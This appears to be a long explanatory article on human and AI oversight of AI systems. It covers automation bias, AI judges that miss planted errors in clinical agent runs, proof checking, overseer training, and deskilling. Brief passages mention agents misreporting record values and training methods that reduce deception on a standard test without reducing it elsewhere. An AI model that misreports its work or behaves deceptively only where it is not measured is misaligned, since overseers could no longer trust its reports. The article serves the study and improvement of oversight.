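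There is no sign that people with help had better reasons when they disagreed with the AI. Among the questions that only the people or only the AI got right, the people were right 45% of the time without help and 40% of the time with candidate answers.

Seeing the right answer did not always help. On some questions about lying, Claude Sonnet preferred a wrong answer although another of its candidates was right. Among people who chose one of the candidates on these questions, only 11% chose the right one, fewer than if they had picked at random. They could not see which answer Claude Sonnet preferred. Its reasons for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive, or the questions may have misled people and the AI in the same way.

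Assistance also made people more likely to approve the robot plans. They recognised 89.7% of the detailed dangerous plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with divided questions, while their accuracy on safe plans rose with help. We would expect this if the criterion, c, had moved towards trust.

Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so some of the differences in results may come from who took part in each. The AI used for comparison could search the web on two of the eight sets of questions, but the assistants could not. This may help explain why candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on one of those two sets. On another set, about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

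An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people two candidate answers to the questions about which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right and 5.3 points, not statistically significant, where they were wrong. Dividing questions into smaller ones raised accuracy by 25 points in a test of reading long texts but did not improve detection of deception. In the deception test, the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation, not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. Someone would have had to know what deception looks like to divide the task usefully.

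Shi and colleagues tested whether combining an AI's answers with those of people working alone would improve accuracy. Across 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and sources, even with the best selection rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. Always choosing the right answer when either source had it would have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for the AI alone, but nobody knows in advance which source is right.

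Assistants that supply evidence seem more promising. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and other evidence without the AI's verdict. They didn't have to search for the evidence themselves, but they still had to work out what it meant. This kind of help should therefore work best for questions like whether a cited article exists, where anyone can understand the evidence once they have it.

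### AI judges working alone

If people with an AI assistant mostly repeat the AI's mistakes, an organisation might reasonably use the AI alone. The case for this is strong when the people are untrained. Across the tasks in the study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9% of questions correctly, while majority votes among people recruited online were right on 49.9%. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Stronger models have appeared since, so the gap has probably grown.

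A model that answers questions well may still miss another model's errors, because the two may make the same ones. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Claude Sonnet's errors and Gemini's, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. A person who is less accurate than a second model can therefore sometimes catch an error that the second model would repeat.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured how well AI judges catch errors by AI agents. The agents worked in a simulated medical-records system, where they looked up test results and ordered drugs. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error, such as a dose ten times too high or an order placed without the required blood test. Six freely available language models judged every run. Ghafouri scored each judge by subtracting the share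 of correct runs it flagged from the share of faulty runs it flagged. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

The judges scored much higher when they could see more than the agent's final answer. With only that answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs and scored about 0. They scored 0.75 when they saw the agent's actions, the records system's responses and the agent's written reasoning. On average, they caught 84% of the planted errors and flagged 6% of correct runs, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.5.

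The records system's responses raised the score most, by 0.39. The agent's reasoning did not raise the score overall, and it made judges worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value from the records. The reasoning may have affected judges much as written explanations affected lay people, by giving them a plausible story instead of something they could check.

Medical training did not improve the judges. MedGemma is a version of Google's Gemma 3 with further training by Google on medical material. It scored 0.73, while the general version of the same size scored 0.81. MedGemma also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, all of which the other five judges caught. This compares only two models, but it is a reason for caution about choosing a judge by its medical label.

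Some judges had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it. Ghafouri reviewed 40 cases in which a judge had approved a faulty run. In nine of them, the judge had noted in its explanation that a reported value contradicted the records. Human experts can also recognise a fault and let it through, though presumably for different reasons.

Using several judges helped less than one might expect because they tended to miss the same errors. If each of six judges caught 84% of errors and their misses were unrelated, a majority of at least four would catch about 94%. A majority actually caught 87%, and the score rose from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85 for all six. A simple program that checked fixed rules, such as whether a blood test came before an order, complemented the judges much better than they complemented each other.

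| Planted error | Caught by fixed rules | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|
| Required blood test skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong unit for a dose or value | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Value from the records misreported | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the judges caught 97%. This result is biased in the rules' favor, because Ghafouri selected the correct runs partly by checking that they passed those rules, so the rules could not raise a false alarm. The program also still required expertise, because someone had to know which tests must come before which drugs and write that down before the agents started work.

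False alarms would still be a burden in practice. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, about three-quarters of the best judge's warnings would be false. The study used short tasks and fairly small models, and stronger models might catch more faults. But no judge can detect a skipped blood test from the final answer alone if that answer is the same with or without the test.

### Work without an answer key

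Ghafouri knew which runs were faulty because she had planted the faults. In much expert work, nobody has a list of correct answers, and judgments can only be checked against those of other experts.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by a language model, then discussed their scores in pairs. Before the discussions, they barely agreed. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers outside their pair shared that preference only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, counting only the judgments that the researchers felt strongly about.

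The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores clearly differ. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would choose the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and most others were close to chance. Each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test cannot reliably rank the models, but the gap between the best one and the researchers is probably real.

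Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research judgment. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Better instructions or training might fix these mistakes fairly quickly.

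A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote little and could not search the web. Any test of this kind is also limited because a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks wherever the researchers were wrong.

Models do far better when their work is judged by experimental results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models and 24 human experts design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and scored the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing power, and at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods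 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and the agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas.

In both experiments, the AI could try something, see a score and try again, whereas a judge of research proposals gets no such feedback. Where good measurements exist, AI can replace much of the expertise needed to find a solution, but people still need to know whether the measurements capture what they care about. An agent that reduces deception on a standard test may not have reduced it elsewhere, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tried the methods on tests the agents had not used.

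### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics has the most reliable automatic check. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, nobody needs to follow the argument to know that the conclusion holds. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes the November 2026 announcement that Claude had helped produce a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

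The expert must then check that the formal statement means what people intended. Lean cannot check this, because it has only the statement. Suppose a gym wants proof that its timetable program works, and someone writes the requirement as "merge two classes if the second starts at or before the time the first ends". The faulty program from the coding experiment, which merged back-to-back classes, meets this requirement. Lean would accept a proof that the program was correct, because the error is in the requirement.

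A requirement can also leave something out. A program meant to sort a list of names might come with a proof that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list also meets this requirement, unless the requirement adds that the output must contain the same names as the input. Even familiar symbols can mislead. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, which cannot be negative, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different there.

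Checking a statement is usually far less work than checking its proof. A mathematician can check a statement of the Riemann hypothesis by reading a few lines, provided the definitions behind it are sound, while the proof may be enormously long. The saving is smaller for ordinary software, because a full list of requirements can be as long as the program, and the people who understand the requirements may not be able to read them in formal language. There is no saving when identifying melanoma in a photograph of a mole, because nobody knows how to write a formal definition of what melanoma looks like.

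## Whether training helps people catch errors

No proof assistant can check a diagnosis of melanoma, so a person still has to judge it. Years of medical training would prepare them to do that, but an employer is more likely to offer a short course on AI. The course could warn people that the system makes mistakes, teach them which cases it gets wrong, let them practise on failures, or explain an overseer's duties. Practice on failures has the most encouraging results so far, though it seems to help mainly with the kind of failure people practised on.

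### Warnings

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested in three experiments whether a short warning is enough. Participants played doctors diagnosing a fictional disease from images of dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. After some practice, they classified 60 images with advice from a supposed AI system and then 25 without it. The advice was right for 50 images and wrong for the other ten, which all had a narrow 60% to 40% majority of one colour.

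In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about accuracy. In the other two experiments, some of the participants, all recruited online, read that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third experiment also had a group that read this warning but received no recommendations from the AI. The table shows how often each group misclassified the type of image that the AI got wrong.

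| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, never any AI | 4% | 6% |

The general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment, but in the third it made almost no difference while the AI was on. After the AI was turned off, the warned group did better than the unwarned group, but not significantly. The difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not significant either, so there is little evidence that "20% wrong" works better.

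Participants apparently knew without being warned that the AI made mistakes. In the first experiment, those who had read nothing about its accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time. The true figure was 17%, and this group's estimate was closer than those of the two informed groups, yet it made the most errors. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people with AI advice said they had noticed errors in it. People can know roughly how often a system is wrong without knowing which outputs to doubt.

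The task was also very easy: people made errors only 4% of the time without AI. Anyone who looked carefully could see which colour was more common, so a warning only had to make people look. In the first experiment, the warning did this without making them noticeably worse on the images where the AI was right. But a nurse who cannot recognise melanoma could look at a mole for much longer and still not know whether to believe the software.

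### General courses on AI

Doctors still follow AI's mistakes after substantial training in how to use it. The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

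Physicians offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the second group was right only about 62% of the time on the other three. The effect on physicians who read the flawed advice may have been larger, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

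Twenty hours of instruction, probably more than most employers would offer, did not make the physicians in the trial reliable checkers. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done worse.

A lecture for medical students had a similarly uncertain effect. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) taught 185 second-year students about AI's capabilities and limitations. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94.

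Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the rest did. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. All the students got the lecture, so we don't know whether it reduced the number who got worse.

### Practice with a system that fails

People seem to learn more from experiencing a failure than from hearing that one is possible. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by opening the relevant gauges and graphs, but each reading disappeared after ten seconds.

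The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. In training, half of the students also experienced two faults that the aid did not report, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Behaviour in the test | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
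|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |

Practice with missed alarms made students watch the system more closely and greatly reduced the share who overlooked the first unreported fault. But it did not make them check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of all students followed its advice and carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups.

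Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the same laboratory that had the reverse result. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. In both experiments, students seem to have learned to distrust only one function of the aid. This is sensible if only one function is unreliable, but it means a course has to include every kind of failure it is meant to prepare people for.

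Experience can also make people less likely to follow wrong advice. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 engineering students a similar task. Before using the aid, the students had to pass a test of diagnosing faults without it. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before giving a wrong one at the end of the session. Only 2 of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with 9 of the other 44 (20.4%).

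Among the students who worked with the aid longest, those who had seen it fail opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify its correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% among those who had not seen it fail. This gap lasted the whole two-hour session, even as trust in the aid partly recovered. It is unclear whether the difference would last through a month of ordinary work.

More checking would not have prevented every error. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that could have exposed it, and four of those five seem to have taken in little of what they saw. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Clinicians can similarly look at a lung nodule for some time without reporting it. An organisation that records only whether its overseers opened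 the evidence would count these students as careful checkers.

In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". These results are compatible with that conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated. But reducing the share of people who follow wrong advice from 20% to 5% would be a large improvement for most employers.

### Experience that teaches the wrong lesson

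Doctors can see a system fail repeatedly and still not learn that it is unreliable. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 doctors, with an average of 13 years of experience, to decide whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictional patients. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the doctors immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

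The doctors generally trusted the labels anyway. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, and doctors failed to notice that too.

Part of the explanation may be that the doctors' own decisions made the labels look right. Suppose a doctor gives the drug to 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and to 15 of the others. About 19 or 20 patients will recover in the first group and 13 or 14 in the second. The doctor sees more recoveries where the AI predicted them only because more of those patients received the drug. To discover that the labels mean nothing, the doctor has to compare recovery rates among treated patients alone, which are 70% in both groups.

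In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment, seeing an AI system make early errors also didn't make people more careful. The 2,784 participants checked figures that the system had extracted from tables in companies' greenhouse-gas reports, and could accept each figure or flag it as wrong. For some participants, the figures for the first three tables were all wrong, and for others they were all right. Neither this difference nor a bonus for accuracy meaningfully changed how well people checked.

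This seems to conflict with the spacecraft experiments, where one early failure had a large effect. The difference may be that a wrong repair in the simulator left the alarm on, so students could hardly miss the aid's mistake, while someone who accepts a wrong emissions figure may never find out. This would also fit with the programmers described earlier, who caught more silent defects after seeing their results halfway through. If this explanation is right, practice needs to include prompt feedback on what people missed.

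*Bias in the Loop* found that the effort of making corrections mattered more than money. When people had to type a correction for each figure they flagged, they flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. A company could therefore lose some of the benefit of good training by making corrections tedious.

The strongest predictor of performance was people's attitude to AI, which some participants had reported in a survey a week before the task. Sceptics detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. The task cannot have caused these attitudes, because the survey came first. But sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, so making someone more sceptical would not necessarily make them a better checker.

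Other results on attitudes are mixed. Vicente and Matute also found that people who trusted medical AI more had followed more of its wrong advice, but they measured trust after the task, when experience with the AI could already have changed it. In their first experiment, Vinas and colleagues found no significant effect of attitudes on how doctors assigned the drug. It is too early to select overseers with an attitude survey, though an employer might reasonably avoid giving the job to the system's strongest supporters.

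### Teaching people where a system goes wrong

A more useful warning would identify the cases in which to doubt the system. A radiologist could learn, for example, that a particular program often mistakes looping blood vessels for aneurysms. People otherwise gain this system familiarity slowly on the job. One possible remedy for automation bias listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance.

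The closest test gave physicians this information case by case instead of teaching it in advance. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trial design with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

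Physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely, because a single accuracy figure gives no reason to doubt one case more than another.

The result may not fully apply to real errors. The researchers had planted the errors, so other language models had no particular reason to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake that nobody planted, the other three models may make it too, and the light would then be green. The physicians also may not have learned anything they could use without the light.

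Teaching the pattern in advance would avoid that dependence, but the spacecraft experiments suggest that people who learn to watch for one kind of failure may not become more alert to others. The lesson can also go out of date when the developer updates the model. People who have learned that a program confuses looping vessels with aneurysms may keep rejecting its marks after the fault is gone.

### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

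Training can also teach a routine. The best known is cognitive forcing, in which people commit to an answer first so that any disagreement with the machine is visible. The evidence for it is mixed. It seemed to make physicians diagnosing skin diseases less deferential to the machine but no more accurate, and it did not help doctors classifying heart sounds. The students in the exercise by Hayden and colleagues also committed to a ranking first, but of the 91 whose accuracy changed, 26 became less accurate.

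These results make sense because a person who disagrees with the AI still has to decide which of them is wrong, and their first answer is useful evidence only if it is fairly reliable. In the cell-counting task, people without AI were right about 96% of the time on the images that the AI got wrong, so answering first would probably have exposed most of its errors. Many of the doctors listening to heart sounds were much less sure of their own answers.

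Cognitive forcing should therefore help most when people know the subject well but would otherwise not bother to use that knowledge. It also takes time, because people have to do the task themselves before checking the machine's version. That may be acceptable when reading a mammogram, but it defeats the purpose of having an agent write a program.

### Knowing what the job is

Some experts check badly because they redo the machine's work instead of overseeing it. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 12 people who had graded in computer science or psychology oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests. Each group had 20 minutes to check the grades on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to identify possible errors.

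Most of them started grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found they could not finish, and described the work as inefficient and frustrating. One psychologist knew the job was to oversee the AI but said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

After discussing the problem, participants suggested checking only unusual answers, tests with no marks or full marks, and the tests of students who had narrowly failed. Some also considered checking whatever was easiest or most fun, though this could miss the worst errors.

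Which grades the overseer should check depends on the aim. If the aim is to find out whether the AI grades reliably, a random sample works well. If 8 of the 82 grades are wrong, someone who carefully checks 20 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one error. But if the aim is to make sure that no student fails unfairly, the overseer should check every failing grade near the pass mark rather than a random sample.

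The participants wanted the software to make this role clearer. Two groups left out buttons for accepting or rejecting each test because the buttons encouraged people to grade everything. One group separated finding errors from correcting them. The workshops did not measure how many wrong grades people caught, so it is uncertain whether a clearer role improves detection. It would at least help people spend their 20 minutes on the grades that matter.

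### Planted errors at the airport

Organisations can give people practice at catching errors, and measure how well they do, by planting errors in ordinary work. The best-known example is threat image projection at airports, in which software occasionally inserts an image of a fictional threat, such as a gun or a bomb, into the X-ray of a real bag. The screener does not know which bags have an inserted image. After the screener decides, a message reveals the fictional threat so that nobody has to search the bag for it.

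The technique gives screeners practice on something they would otherwise almost never see. It can also make them more willing to flag any bag, just as the image labellers mentioned at the beginning became more willing to report a target when targets were more frequent. The table uses invented figures to show how to tell this shift from an improvement in skill.

| Screener | Threats flagged (H) | Harmless bags flagged (F) | Sensitivity (d′) |
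|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly ever expects a threat | 42% | 1% | 2.1 |
| Expects threats more often | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Has also become better at recognising them | 80% | 4% | 2.6 |

An airport that recorded only the hit rate would see the same improvement in the second and third rows. But in the second row, the screener is no better than before at telling threats from harmless objects, and stops ten times as many harmless bags. This may still be worthwhile, since missing a bomb is much worse than searching a bag.

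As a test, the technique requires many planted images. A screener who catches 16 out of 20 has a measured hit rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. For a screener who catches 160 out of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. Employers should not rank individual screeners on a few weeks of results.

The same method could test people who oversee AI. It could even help estimate how many real errors they miss. If reviewers catch a share H of the planted errors and also find f real ones, the total number of real errors is roughly:

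R = f / H

Suppose reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80%, and find 40 real ones. The estimated total is then 40/0.8 = 50 real errors, of which they missed 10. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If reviewers catch only 40% of the real errors, there were 100, and they missed 60.

That assumption can easily be wrong. In the trial of discharge summaries, doctors removed most of the unsupported statements but missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. A hospital that planted only invented symptoms would conclude that its doctors were excellent at catching errors. The spacecraft experiments suggest that it would also be training them on the wrong kind of error.

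False alarms are harder to count in AI oversight than at an airport. Almost every real bag is harmless, so a flag on a bag without a planted image is nearly always a false alarm. An AI system's ordinary outputs contain an unknown number of real errors, so someone has to examine each flagged output to check whether the reviewer was right. The organisation also needs a reliable way to remove planted errors that reviewers miss, because a fictional dose left in a medical record, unlike a fictional gun in an X-ray image, could be given to a patient.

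### What European law asks of overseers

Article 4 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure that staff who work with AI have sufficient "AI literacy". In November 2025, as part of the digital omnibus, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such measures. The requirements described at the beginning for competent overseers (Article 26) who are aware of automation bias (Article 14) are separate and apply to high-risk systems.

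Vicente and Matute point out that the legislation does not specify which competencies overseers need. A company might therefore argue that a general course provides AI literacy and that an on-screen warning makes people aware of automation bias. But the physicians in Pakistan had taken a longer course than most companies would provide, and the on-screen warning in the third cell-counting experiment barely reduced errors while the AI was on.

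The experiments suggest that a stricter reading of "competence" would be more useful. Overseers would have to practise on the typical failures of their system, with feedback, and then show that they can catch them without rejecting too many correct outputs. Although none of the three articles explicitly requires such a test, a record of hits and false alarms on planted errors would be much better evidence for a company that has to demonstrate competence than a certificate of attendance.

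## How reliance on AI affects the skill of checking it

An overseer who can catch a system's errors today may be unable to in three years if the system does most of the work in between, because the overseer loses the practice that the work provided. Radiologists learn to read mammograms by reading thousands of them, and programmers learn to find faults largely by making them.

### Bainbridge's argument

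In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants, where computers had taken over much of the control and people remained to watch for trouble. The argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. The operator keeps whatever is left, and also has to watch the machine and take over if it fails.
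2. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner keeps overshooting. After a long time spent only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner.
3. Working out what has gone wrong requires knowledge of how the process behaves. People build this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it quickly only if they use it often.
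4. Operators take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill than usual just when they have had little practice.

Operators who only monitor an automated process can still miss its faults. Even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens, and they can't recognise a fault unless they know how the process should behave. Managers can make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

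*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* argues that organisations have an incentive not to pay for the practice that maintains their staff's checking skills. In its numerical example, staff working with a very informative automated checker catch 99.3% of errors, compared with 86.8% with a less informative one. But extra human skill adds so little to the more informative checker that the organisation stops paying for practice. When the checker fails, the staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in the organisation with the less informative checker. They could catch 50.6% by accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, but they would be no better at telling errors from correct work (their sensitivity, d′, would still be only about 0.9). The inputs are invented, so the example illustrates the incentive but doesn't predict the size of the effect.

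Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Deskilling can therefore mean that an experienced person loses a skill or that a beginner never acquires it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that loss is easier to notice, because people do worse on tests they used to pass, and that the remedy is in principle simple, because they can start practising again. A beginner has no earlier score for comparison.

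### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

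Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the roughly three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

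The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The doctors may have been busier, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result, but the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, or how long the doctors had spent looking for adenomas.

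The results with AI make it more plausible that the mix of patients changed. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, a smaller share than they had found earlier without it. The doctors may have become worse even with the software's help, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, though chance could also explain a gap of this size.

Another objection seems weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This 20% drop is almost the same as the relative fall in the detection rate, and the study was probably too small for it to be statistically significant. Detection of advanced adenomas did stay level, but they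 are usually larger, and a less attentive doctor would probably miss small adenomas first.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The later period included 734 colonoscopies with AI, or about 39 per doctor, not counting the first 100 procedures at each centre. So little exposure seems unlikely to have undone an average of almost 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without AI, which would be closer to automation complacency than to losing the ability to recognise adenomas. They cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

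*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such fall in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often doctors found at least one adenoma (in Poland) or at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (in Norway). For Poland, the last two columns cover the same three months.

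| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. They also seemed to do better after it was turned off, but that gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy.

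Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill. However, the Norwegian trial was poorly suited to detecting a loss among experienced doctors. AI did not help them find more polyps, so they may hardly have relied on it. The results also don't rule out a fall of about 5 percentage points in their detection rate, so the two studies are statistically compatible.

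A three-year study at a single Japanese centre, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), also found no decline in adenoma detection in colonoscopies done without AI. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that developers of the software were on the study team. In February 2026, the Japanese researchers wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods for definitive conclusions.

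### Programmers who never learned

The evidence that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers completed two exercises with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

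According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The AI group finished the exercises about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked participants to find and diagnose errors in code, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, but a plausible explanation is that participants without AI got more practice at debugging. The median participant in that group ran into three errors during the exercises, compared with one in the AI group, and had to resolve them alone.

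Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted participants by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
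| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

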